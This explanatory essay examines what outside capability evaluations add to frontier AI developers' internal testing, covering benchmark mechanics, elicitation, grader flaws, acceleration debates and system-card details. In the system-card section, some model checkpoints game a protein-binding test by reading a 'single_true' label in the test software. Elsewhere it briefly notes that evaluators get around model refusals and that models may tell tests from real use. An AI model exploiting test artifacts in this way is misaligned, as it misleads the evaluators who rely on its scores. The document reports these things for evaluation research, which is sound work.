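# What external evaluations add to frontier AI developers' own capability testing

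## Internal and external evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a faulty program or break into a practice computer system. Companies test their own models this way while they build them, and universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes test the same models from outside. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes these evaluations from tests for bad behaviour, such as lying, and from assessments of a company's safety procedures. The contribution of outside testers is hardest to see in capability evaluations, because the company that trained the model was already measuring the same thing before anyone else could use it.

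Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lagging developers are companies or groups whose models trail the best ones, often by months. Each frontier developer has an internal evaluation suite, which is all the tests, usage data and staff judgements it uses to measure its own models. Outsiders see little of it. An external evaluation is a capability test that someone other than the model's developer designs or runs.

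### From a task to a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software engineers, defines the basic terms. A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader determines whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a piece of code, a second model with a marking scheme, or a human expert. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it through the task.

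SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability, contains 500 tasks, each based on a fault that a user reported in a real, publicly available program and a human programmer then fixed. One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, which checks every new username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the true end, on two lines of code.

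The model gets the user's report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must find the two lines by itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how this research group runs the benchmark independently. The model receives a short prompt containing the problem, the available tools, the token budget (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write) and a warning not to alter the tests. It can run commands and edit files. After each action, it sees the result and a reminder of its remaining budget, then acts again, up to 2 million tokens of fresh reading and writing. It has no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history because it contains the human fix.

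OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests hidden from the model. Tests in the first set fail on the broken code and pass once the fault is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could submit a username with a trailing line break and check that it is rejected. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct repair, so they catch a model that fixes the username check but breaks something else. The model's benchmark score is the share of tasks on which it passes every test in both sets.

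A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so its reported success rate depends on how repeated attempts are scored. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. Anthropic's guide calls the first measure pass^k and the second pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a developer reports one and an external evaluator reports the other, they will seem to disagree about the model even though their data are identical.

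The harness matters as much. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and ran key models again. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the methods the institute uses: better prompts, different sampling settings, extra training on the subject of the test, ways around the model's refusals, and added software tools. The institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a determined user might get from a model. It also warned that evaluators who tune their methods on the tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so it keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

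Graders can also be faulty. In one coding task that OpenAI examined, the hidden test required two leading spaces where the example shown to the model had one, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That means about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or a sixth, are flawed even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, asked software maintainers, who decide what enters a project, to review patches that had passed the automated grader, and found that they would reject many of them.

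A model may also have seen the test problems during training. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the ID of the Django username task, the model reproduced the fix, including the changed pattern and the line numbers. Its score on this task would therefore be weak evidence of its skill at repairing software. Evaluators usually address this problem with a held-out set, a group of test problems they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Benchmarks also become less useful at saturation, when models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

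The 500 repairs also do not represent software engineering in general. An experienced engineer could make about 90% of them in under an hour, according to Epoch AI. Human timings like these allow a different kind of score called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

### Four arrangements under one name

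The term "external evaluation" covers at least four arrangements, which differ in who writes the tasks, who runs the model and who sees the result first.

A developer may run a public benchmark on its own model, as frontier developers did with SWE-bench Verified across many model releases. The underlying tasks came from academic researchers, but OpenAI organised the expert review that cut 1,699 candidate problems to 500. Each developer then chose its own harness and sometimes its own subset. Epoch AI records that OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outsiders supply the problems and the scoring rule, but the developer produces the score and sees it first, so it learns from outsiders at most that the problems were worth posing.

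A developer cannot reproduce an external result in-house when the owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions and does the testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, from the data company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre, CAISSI. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right; the best got about 67%. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the company withholds the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A developer may still have chemistry questions of its own that lead to the same conclusion.

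Pre-release testing by an institute goes further, because the evaluator works on a model that the public does not yet have. The AI Security Institute describes three levels of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying rise in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and new attack methods. For large jumps, domain experts probe the model over several weeks, and the institute may run trials that compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. Pre-release testing is the most thorough form of outside testing, though evaluators often have limited time and access.

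The last arrangement may involve no new test. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. This finding is about the argument, so it can be correct even if every number in the report is right and the risk is low. A developer could learn a good deal about its reasoning from such a review without learning anything about what its model can do.

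Real arrangements mix these types. Epoch AI, an outside organisation, runs SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to materials including unfinished models, source code and evaluation data. One of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended and look for what those tests miss. This is a review of evidence, but it could easily turn into new testing.

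### New to whom?

The marginal information in an evaluation result is what a recipient learns from it that they did not already know. An external evaluation has three possible recipients: the model's developer, other developers, and the public, which includes governments, independent researchers and customers. The same result can be very informative to one recipient and add nothing for another, so its value has to be judged separately for each.

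Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 80% of a set of coding tasks, and an outside group repeats the test and also gets 80%. The public gains independent confirmation of a figure it previously had only from a company with a product to sell, and rival developers can treat that figure as a reliable target. The company learns almost nothing. Suppose instead that the outside group uses a better harness and gets 90%. The company has underrated its own model and, if it had not tried that harness, has learned something it can use immediately. A result of 60% would be harder to interpret, because the outside group may have elicited the model's capabilities badly or the company may have tuned its set-up to the test. Finding out which would take more work.

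Much of the writing on outside assessment is about confirming results, as in the 80% case, rather than discovering new ones, as in the 90% case. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. They argue for audits largely on the grounds that customers, insurers and governments need reasons to believe what developers tell them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, lists three functions for outsiders: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An assessor asked to confirm the developer's work can do so perfectly without telling the developer anything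 new.

However, an evaluation meant only to replicate a developer's test can also produce new findings. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that replication often reveals implementation errors in the original test, or a sensitivity to small changes of wording that the developer's team had not explored. Conversely, a finding can surprise external evaluators without being new to the developer. In the DualChem study, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The research lead at Scale AI called this the most surprising result, but her surprise is not evidence that the developers were surprised. Showing that an evaluation told a developer something new requires some sign of what the developer knew beforehand, or a change that it made afterwards. Brundage and colleagues describe such changes, reporting that British and American government testers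 found safety problems that developers fixed before release. External evaluators can therefore tell developers something new, although finding a flaw in a safeguard is different from finding an unsuspected capability.

Who can learn from an evaluation depends on whether its results are published. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, so any new results could inform a developer but not the public. A published benchmark table is available to everyone. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* includes the question of how far trailing models are behind leading ones in different fields. This interests investors and governments, and a lagging developer can use the same table to see where it is weakest.

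What external evaluations add matters to safety researchers because many of them build capability tests. In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, the opening contributor objected that a benchmark of research skill looks most useful to someone trying to build an AI that does research. Others replied that the large laboratories already have internal benchmarks, and that progress is "not bottlenecked on benchmarks". Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, still listed faster AI development among the downsides of publishing benchmarks, against benefits such as better forecasts and earlier warnings. If developers already know more than outsiders can tell them, researchers can publish tests that benefit governments and the public with little risk of speeding up development. Otherwise,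 the same tests may help build stronger models. Tests can be used this way, as Anthropic's guide shows when it advises engineers to start with tasks that their systems mostly fail, so that teams have "a hill to climb". The dispute is over whether frontier developers would have enough such tasks without outside help.

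## The argument from theory

People who think frontier developers would have enough tasks without outside help usually argue that developers learn very little from an outside test, so publishing it does very little to speed them up. That conclusion can be wrong even if developers do learn very little, because investors and rival companies also read test results.

### Enough benchmarks already

Charlie Steiner, a safety researcher who opened the online discussion of capability benchmarks, objected that benchmarks of research skill mostly help people building an AI researcher. He was unsure who else would use them, but suggested possibly legislators writing rules or police deciding when to cut the power to a data centre. One participant suggested that publishing a benchmark would mainly inform society, because the public never learns how models score on developers' internal benchmarks.

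A pseudonymous commenter, throwaway 2025, replied that progress is "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that more benchmarks are "extremely unlikely to make any significant difference to capabilities progress". The commenter gave no evidence, and readers can't tell from a pseudonym whether the commenter had ever seen a developer's private tests.

The claim applies to a new benchmark only if the developer already measures the same thing about as well. A benchmark that fills a gap in the developer's own testing might still be useful.

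Another participant recalled the argument that a benchmark whose tasks cover a small fraction of a field can measure ability in that field while offering little material to train on. This argument does not depend on what developers have in-house. It is a fair point about training on the tasks themselves, but a team could still train two versions of a model on other data and use the benchmark score to pick the better one.

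### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, gave the fullest version of the argument. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began as an evaluation team, and wrote the post at that team's request. He wanted evaluators to share tasks, scores, descriptions of where models do well and badly, and details of agents, which are programs that let a model act over many steps. He wanted them to share even details that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, if those details were hard to separate from the results.

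He argued that people who work with language models already have a strong intuitive picture of what the models can do. Written results are most useful to people without that experience, and the people pushing hardest for faster progress seemed to him the least sensitive to such results. He also thought that recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and better efficiency, with little help from researchers' detailed knowledge of what models could not do. In any case, several groups had independently thought of ideas such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

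Christiano expected some acceleration, mostly because good results attract interest and money, but he thought the harm was smaller than it looks. He guessed that if better agents bring progress forward by one day now, slower progress later will give back half a day, because people will already have made the easy improvements. He valued a day of preparation later, when AI systems are powerful and researchers can study their failures directly, at about two days now, so the half day regained would cancel the day lost. But he was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days for the time regained, which puts the net effect anywhere between a loss of one day and a gain worth 0.8 of a day now.

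He also believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. Combining these estimates, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. This guess compares effects on the whole world, so it could be right even if developers learn something. Most of his reasons for expecting little acceleration, including the payback and the diminishing returns on money already flowing into AI, would hold even if developers learned a fair amount. Evidence that external evaluations teach frontier developers something would therefore weaken the bottleneck claim more than it would weaken Christiano's conclusion.

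One of the benefits Christiano lists requires developers to learn from outside evaluations, so he cannot be assuming that they already know everything about their systems. He worried that companies would take too few precautions if they underestimated their own systems, for instance by wrongly believing that a model could not distinguish a test from real use. A developer learns something new from an outside result that corrects this mistake, and evidence that a model is more dangerous than expected is often evidence that it is more capable. His position is still consistent, because the same result could change a company's security spending a lot and its research speed hardly at all.

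### The case that measurement speeds up development

In a February 2026 reply to Charlie_Guthmann's question about whether benchmarking does more good than harm, Michael Dickens called faster AI development by far the biggest harm. He thought benchmarks encourage investment by making progress more visible, and also help the companies directly. Another participant agreed and added that public rankings give companies a clear target and a reason to compete for first place.

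*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) discusses how evaluations affect investors. Its writer built one of the tasks in METR's test suite and is now "less proud" of such work. The essay focuses on METR's time-horizon graph, which shows AI models completing longer and longer tasks. The leading venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and cited METR's measurements. An article in The Atlantic used the same graph as evidence against an AI bubble.

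The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with the curve. A published trend in AI ability could work the same way. Publication could speed up development even if the bottleneck claim is entirely true, because no developer would have to train on METR's tasks or learn anything about its own model.

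A reply to the essay pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, too late to affect any model released before then. That is correct, but the graph may still have affected later models. The reply also argued that scaling laws for AI ability are closer to physics than to Moore's law, because they do not depend on anyone's will. This is less convincing because, even if such a law determines how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, investors decide how much computing power to pay for.

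The essay's argument also has a gap, because Sequoia might have invested just as much without the graph. A METR researcher, writing online in a personal capacity, suggested three signs that would appear if the main effect of the time-horizon work were more investment in self-improving AI: companies would be asking METR how to make their models act more independently, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company roadmaps would name target horizons. These signs are useful to look for, but a venture capitalist's enthusiasm would produce none of them.

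*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to two defences of work that advances capabilities: that others would soon do the same work anyway, and that progress now prevents a sudden jump later. Christiano uses versions of both. The essay calls for much stronger evidence before anyone relies on them. It is about deliberate work on capabilities rather than measurement, but evaluators often have to build agents to test models. One participant in an online debate speculated that the makers of AutoGPT, an early agent program, may have taken inspiration from the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI described in the safety report it published with the model. The same person guessed that this made a difference of a few weeks at most, because others were already building similar programs.

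### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra had to settle the question in practice in 2023, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and wanted to fund better measurements of what language models and agents can do in the real world. She expected this work to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but thought the benefits were larger. The measurements could convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and they would let governments and companies tie precautions to measured abilities.

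Before going ahead, Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the funding, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Their first instincts had been less favourable, with 16 liking the proposal and 11 feeling torn. The 25 who were positive or leaned positive are a majority of all 47, so the 17 who did not reply could not have reversed the result.

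The survey is weak evidence about how AI companies use benchmarks, and it does not show that developers learn nothing from outside measurements. Cotra's email told the recipients that she expected the work to speed up AI, so a positive answer means they thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. She had also picked the recipients, in a field where many people know each other, and one of them was Christiano, her husband. Cotra wanted to know whether she would be going against the judgement of informed colleagues, and 25 to 1 is a clear answer to that question.

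One respondent, Oliver Habryka, thought it seemed fine to spend less than about $1 million on further training of existing models, but not to spend $5 million on a training run to make frontier models better at games. Open Philanthropy similarly refused to fund proposals whose main aim was to design better agents, though it accepted that some projects would improve agents incidentally while producing baseline scores. It had awarded $25 million by July 2024, and in February 2025 it announced a new call for work on capability evaluations.

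The original call was for benchmarks on which scores would rise gradually, for example through partial credit and a range of tasks from simple to very difficult. Gradual scores let governments see an ability coming. They also let an engineer see whether a small change to a model helped, which is impossible on a test that every model fails completely. The same qualities can therefore make a benchmark good for both forecasting and development.

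### Producing facts and analysing them

Buck Shlegeris (2026), of the safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two jobs that people often group together as outside assessment. One is generating facts, as METR and the AI Security Institute do when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. The other is analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris suspects that during the most dangerous period, outsiders should generate "only a pretty small subset of the facts" and developers should report the rest.

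This is advice about how to divide the work. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills, and sees little reason for specialists who break into a company's computers to belong to the organisation that judges the company's overall risk. His view is compatible with the bottleneck claim but does not support it, since the few facts outsiders generate might be ones that developers would never have found. It also suggests that outsiders could contribute a lot without running any new tests.

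In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, METR concluded that a survey Anthropic had cited about the use of its models was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Surveying more people would fix a small sample but not bad framing, because every new respondent would answer the same questions.

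### How much one test adds

A simple calculation shows how much these positions depend on what the recipient already knows. All its numbers are invented because developers do not publish the error of their private test suites in this form.

Treat a model's ability in some field as one unknown number. Before any test, each recipient's uncertainty about it has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance between the best guess and the truth. A test reports the true ability plus some error, and a more accurate test has a smaller error variance. If all these uncertainties follow bell curves and the errors are independent, combining the evidence is easy. Divide 1 by each variance, add the results, and divide 1 by the total:

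remaining variance = 1 / (1 + 1/internal error variance + 1/external error variance)

Suppose the external evaluation has an error variance of 0.5, so that it adds 2 to the total. A frontier developer's internal evaluation suite is much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.1, so it adds 10. The internal suite alone therefore leaves a variance of 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11. Adding the external evaluation reduces this to 1/13, removing 15% of the remaining uncertainty.

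The gain in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new. A gain of one bit halves the typical error. The frontier developer gains ½ log₂(13/11), or 0.12 bits. A lagging developer with a weaker suite gains more from the same outside test, and an outsider who has no other tests gains the most.

| Recipient | Internal error variance | Variance before | Variance after | Uncertainty removed | Information gained |
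|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 0.1 | 1/11 | 1/13 | 15% | 0.12 bits |
| Lagging developer | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 40% | 0.37 bits |
| Outsider | No suite | 1 | 1/3 | 67% | 0.79 bits |

The outsider gains between six and seven times as much information as the frontier developer. This falls within Christiano's range of 5 to 10 only by coincidence, because his ratio compares benefits with harms, and other error variances would give other figures. Whatever the figures, the recipient who knows less gains more as long as the errors are independent.

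The frontier developer gains 0.12 bits from a single outside test. Ten such tests of the same quality, with independent errors, would reduce its variance from 1/11 to 1/31, removing 65% of the remaining uncertainty. Each external benchmark could therefore add "almost nothing new" even if all of them together add a substantial amount. If the tests resemble each other and share their errors, they will add much less in total.

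A frontier developer is also an outsider to its competitors' models. If an institute publishes a result on a model before its release, the model's developer may gain 0.12 bits of information while rivals gain up to 0.79. Rivals can run their own tests once the model is on sale, so the advantage of learning the result early may last only weeks, but those weeks matter to a company deciding how hard to race.

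### When the leader has more to learn

The frontier developer in the table gains so little from the outside test because its own tests already measure the same ability well. It would gain more if the outside test covered a new ability, or if its own tests were weak or shared a hidden fault.

#### A new ability

Suppose a developer knows one ability of its model perfectly and has never tested a second. How much it can infer about the second depends on the correlation between them, r, which is 1 if the first ability predicts the second exactly and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. Knowing the first ability leaves a variance of 1 − r² in the second. At r = 0.9 this variance is 0.19, and the same outside test reduces it by 28%, to 1/(1/0.19 + 2), or about 0.14. At r = 0.6 the variance starts at 0.64, and the test reduces it by 56%.

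A developer can still learn quite a lot from testing a new ability that correlates strongly with an old one. Even with perfect knowledge of the old ability, the correlation would have to reach about 0.95 for the developer to learn as little from the test as the 15% in the table.

METR faces the same problem with its own tasks. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein said he hoped the tasks were diverse enough for results on them to correlate strongly with abilities that METR does not test. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested setting aside a fifth of the tasks and checking whether results on the rest predicted results on that fifth. Rein replied that the tasks set aside should differ systematically from the rest, and that METR had not done this. He is right, because a random fifth of a set of coding tasks would also be coding tasks, and predicting results on them would be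 little evidence that coding scores predict skill in chemistry.

Rein also recalled a METR comparison across fields. On tasks where a model must look at a screen and click on things, time horizons seemed to double about as fast as in other fields, but they were only around a couple of minutes long. So two abilities can improve at the same rate while one remains far behind the other. A developer can use the correlation to estimate a known gap in the next model, but someone has to measure the gap first.

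#### A shortfall in every internal test

The basic calculation assumes that errors are independent and so tend to cancel out, but an elicitation shortfall pushes scores in the same direction. If a company's harness gives the model poor tools, every score it produces will tend to be too low, even if a hundred of them are consistent with each other.

Suppose the developer corrects for the average shortfall but is unsure of its exact size, which has a variance of 0.3. Even unlimited internal testing then leaves a variance of 1/(1 + 1/0.3), or about 0.23. An outside test free of the shortfall removes 32% of this variance, about twice as much as in the table, but one that uses the same poor tools removes none. A developer that does not suspect a shortfall is worse off, because many consistent scores will make it confident in the wrong figure.

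*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats an evaluation result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester lacked the right prompt or tool. One external success can therefore overturn many internal failures, while an external failure is weak evidence against an internal success. The paper also warns that the tasks may be too narrow, and that people using a model freely may find approaches that no evaluator tried. Developers and external testers can therefore miss the same ability.

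Shared errors can also make a model look better than it is. Rein described a randomised trial in which METR found that open-source software developers badly misjudged how much AI systems sped them up. The systems actually slowed them down by about 20% on average. A company that asks a thousand of its engineers how much time AI saves them could get a thousand answers that share the same mistake. The calculation therefore supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that independent methods are valuable. When internal tests share a fault, a rough test that uses a different method can be more useful than a very precise copy of the tests the developer already runs.

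#### A weak suite

The table shows that a lagging developer gains more than a leader. In general, if the internal error variance is s, the share that the outside test removes is 2/(3 + 1/s). This is 15% when s is 0.1, 40% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 1. It approaches 67% as s grows and the internal suite becomes worthless.

A large, well-funded developer may not have a small s in every field. A company that leads in coding, with millions of programmers using its product, may have only a few chemistry questions and no one on staff who can judge their quality. It would then learn as much from an outside chemistry test as a lagging developer does. The bottleneck claim is most plausible for the abilities that a company sells, because it has the strongest reasons to measure those.

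### From information to decisions

Bits measure how much sharper a belief becomes. A sharper belief has practical value only if it might lead somebody to act differently.

Suppose the developer will add expensive safeguards if its estimate of a model's ability passes a certain threshold. Before the outside test, it can calculate how far the result is likely to move that estimate. The standard deviation of the change is the square root of 1/11 − 1/13, or about 0.118. If the estimate is 0.05 below the threshold, the test has about one chance in three of raising it past the threshold. If the estimate is 0.5 below, the chance is about 1 in 85,000. The developer gains 0.12 bits of information in either case, but in the second it could skip the test and almost certainly make the same decision.

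An outsider's estimate that starts 0.5 below the same threshold has a 27% chance of crossing it, because the test moves that estimate much further. This makes no difference to a reader who is only curious, but it could matter a great deal to a legislator who has to vote on a bill.

A small piece of information can also matter because of what it is about. Filan gave the example of five skills that an AI would need to improve itself. Going from four of them to all five would make a huge difference, he said, but might barely change a broad average over many tasks. An outside test of the fifth skill could be more important to a developer than a much more informative test of the other four.

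There is some evidence that good measurements surprise even well-informed outsiders. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how AI would progress that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she compared her predictions with METR's time horizons and concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. But critics of capability testing doubt that such revised forecasts lead to action.

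Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes this objection in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*. She argues that no scientific result will replace advocacy, and that findings have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation. Nate Soares, one of the four people in Cotra's survey who had no idea whether her funding would help, saw no workable plan for responding once dangerous capabilities appear. He would have preferred effort to go into hard limits on capabilities straight away.

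Elmore and Soares do not dispute the first step of the bottleneck argument. A frontier developer may well learn almost nothing from a published test. But Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 also depends on large benefits. If the public learns a great deal and nobody acts on it, even a small amount of acceleration could outweigh the benefits.

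## What developers report about their internal tests

A frontier developer has good reason to ignore outside tests only if its own are better. Developers describe some of their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The cards confirm that developers have material nobody else can get. But many of a developer's tests were first developed outside the company, and new models soon become too capable for the tests to measure well.

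### Where the tests come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's flagship model in three fields where OpenAI fears severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (doing AI research). OpenAI's safety policy defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI ran 22 capability tests across these fields. Two partners, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the security company Irregular, ran additional tests.

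| Field | OpenAI's own tasks | Public benchmarks, some adapted | Partners' tasks or data, run by OpenAI | Tests run by partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | TroubleshootingBench; protein binding | ProtocolQA Open-Ended; DNA sequence design | Virology troubleshooting; tacit knowledge; AAV capsid packaging; SHP2 protein function; coronavirus cell entry; phage–plasmid co-evolution | SecureBio's tests of knowledge and of longer tasks |
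| Cybersecurity | Sandbox Bench; ExploitBench - Internal Port; expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | ExploitBench; ExploitGym; SEC-bench Pro; SRE-Bench | None | Irregular's three suites |
| AI self-improvement | Internal Research Debugging; KernelGen 1P; NanoGPT; MLE-Bench Revised | PostTrainBench Lite | None | None |

Outsiders supplied the tasks or data for 13 of the 22 tests OpenAI ran. The number could be 14, because OpenAI calls the protein-binding data proprietary without naming the owner. Some of OpenAI's own tasks also draw on outside work. MLE-Bench Revised consists of public machine-learning competitions, and ExploitBench - Internal Port applies the format of a public benchmark to newer software flaws.

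The outside share is largest in biology, at eight of ten tests, probably because AI companies have few laboratory results of their own. For one test, the company Velocity Bio supplied unpublished measurements of how 411 small mutations change the activity of SHP2, a human protein. OpenAI gives the model the results for about half of the mutations and asks it to predict others. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect prediction. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so outsiders supplied the data and helped decide how to interpret the score.

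Only one of the five AI self-improvement tests came from outside OpenAI, and no partner ran any of them. OpenAI does seem to rely on itself in this field, the one that matters most to the bottleneck claim.

In its advertising, however, OpenAI emphasizes benchmarks built by outsiders. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Customers can compare these scores with a rival's, which they couldn't do with a score on OpenAI's private research bugs. A benchmark's prominence in a company's publicity therefore doesn't show that the company learned anything from it.

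### What outsiders cannot copy

Those private bugs make up the Internal Research Debugging test. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and asked the model to find and resolve them. Astra solved 32 of the 41 (78%), which was below OpenAI's threshold for High ability. In KernelGen 1P, the model has to write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. No university could build either test without access to the company's code and machines.

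Realistic tasks are scarce even inside a company, though. With only 41 bugs, Astra's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction from chance alone. Sandbox Bench, in which the model attacks software resembling OpenAI's internal systems, has only 22 targets. Astra broke into 10 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but a test with so few targets would miss most modest improvements.

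Developers can also test models that do not refuse. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it refused about 16 others, and counting every refusal as correct would raise its score to 90%. Someone testing the public model cannot find out how many of those 16 it could have answered, and so cannot tell whether it beats the experts.

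Testing a helpful-only model, which the developer trains not to refuse, removes most of this uncertainty. The scores do not always differ much. On the test of coronavirus cell entry, Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model 0.45, and on SHP2 the helpful-only model did slightly worse than Astra. Access matters most where the public version refuses often. A partner can use a helpful-only model only with the developer's permission, as SecureBio did when OpenAI lent it one.

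Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is the version for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An independent group testing Fable through an ordinary account would therefore measure the combined effect of the model's ability and the safeguards.

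Developers can also test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would attach to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some checkpoints had inferred this from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". OpenAI is now retiring the test. An evaluator with only the finished model might never have seen the problem.

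The same episode is a reason to doubt that internal tests are very accurate. OpenAI wrote that label itself or failed to notice it, and had already used the test to judge whether earlier models were approaching Critical ability. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Private tests can contain ordinary mistakes too, and fewer people can find them.

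### Records of real work

A company can also learn about a model by watching its own staff use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by researchers outside the companies (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), similarly warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice. It proposes tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour.

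OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such records in detail. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown greatly over that period. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels.

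These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to the running time as one that spends eight hours completing a useful experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the slowest remaining step limits the pace of research. If agents write code ten times faster but researchers still take a week to choose the next experiment, progress will speed up much less than tenfold.

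OpenAI therefore also tried to measure whether agents succeed. It used an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines a work session and judges the outcome. It also grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

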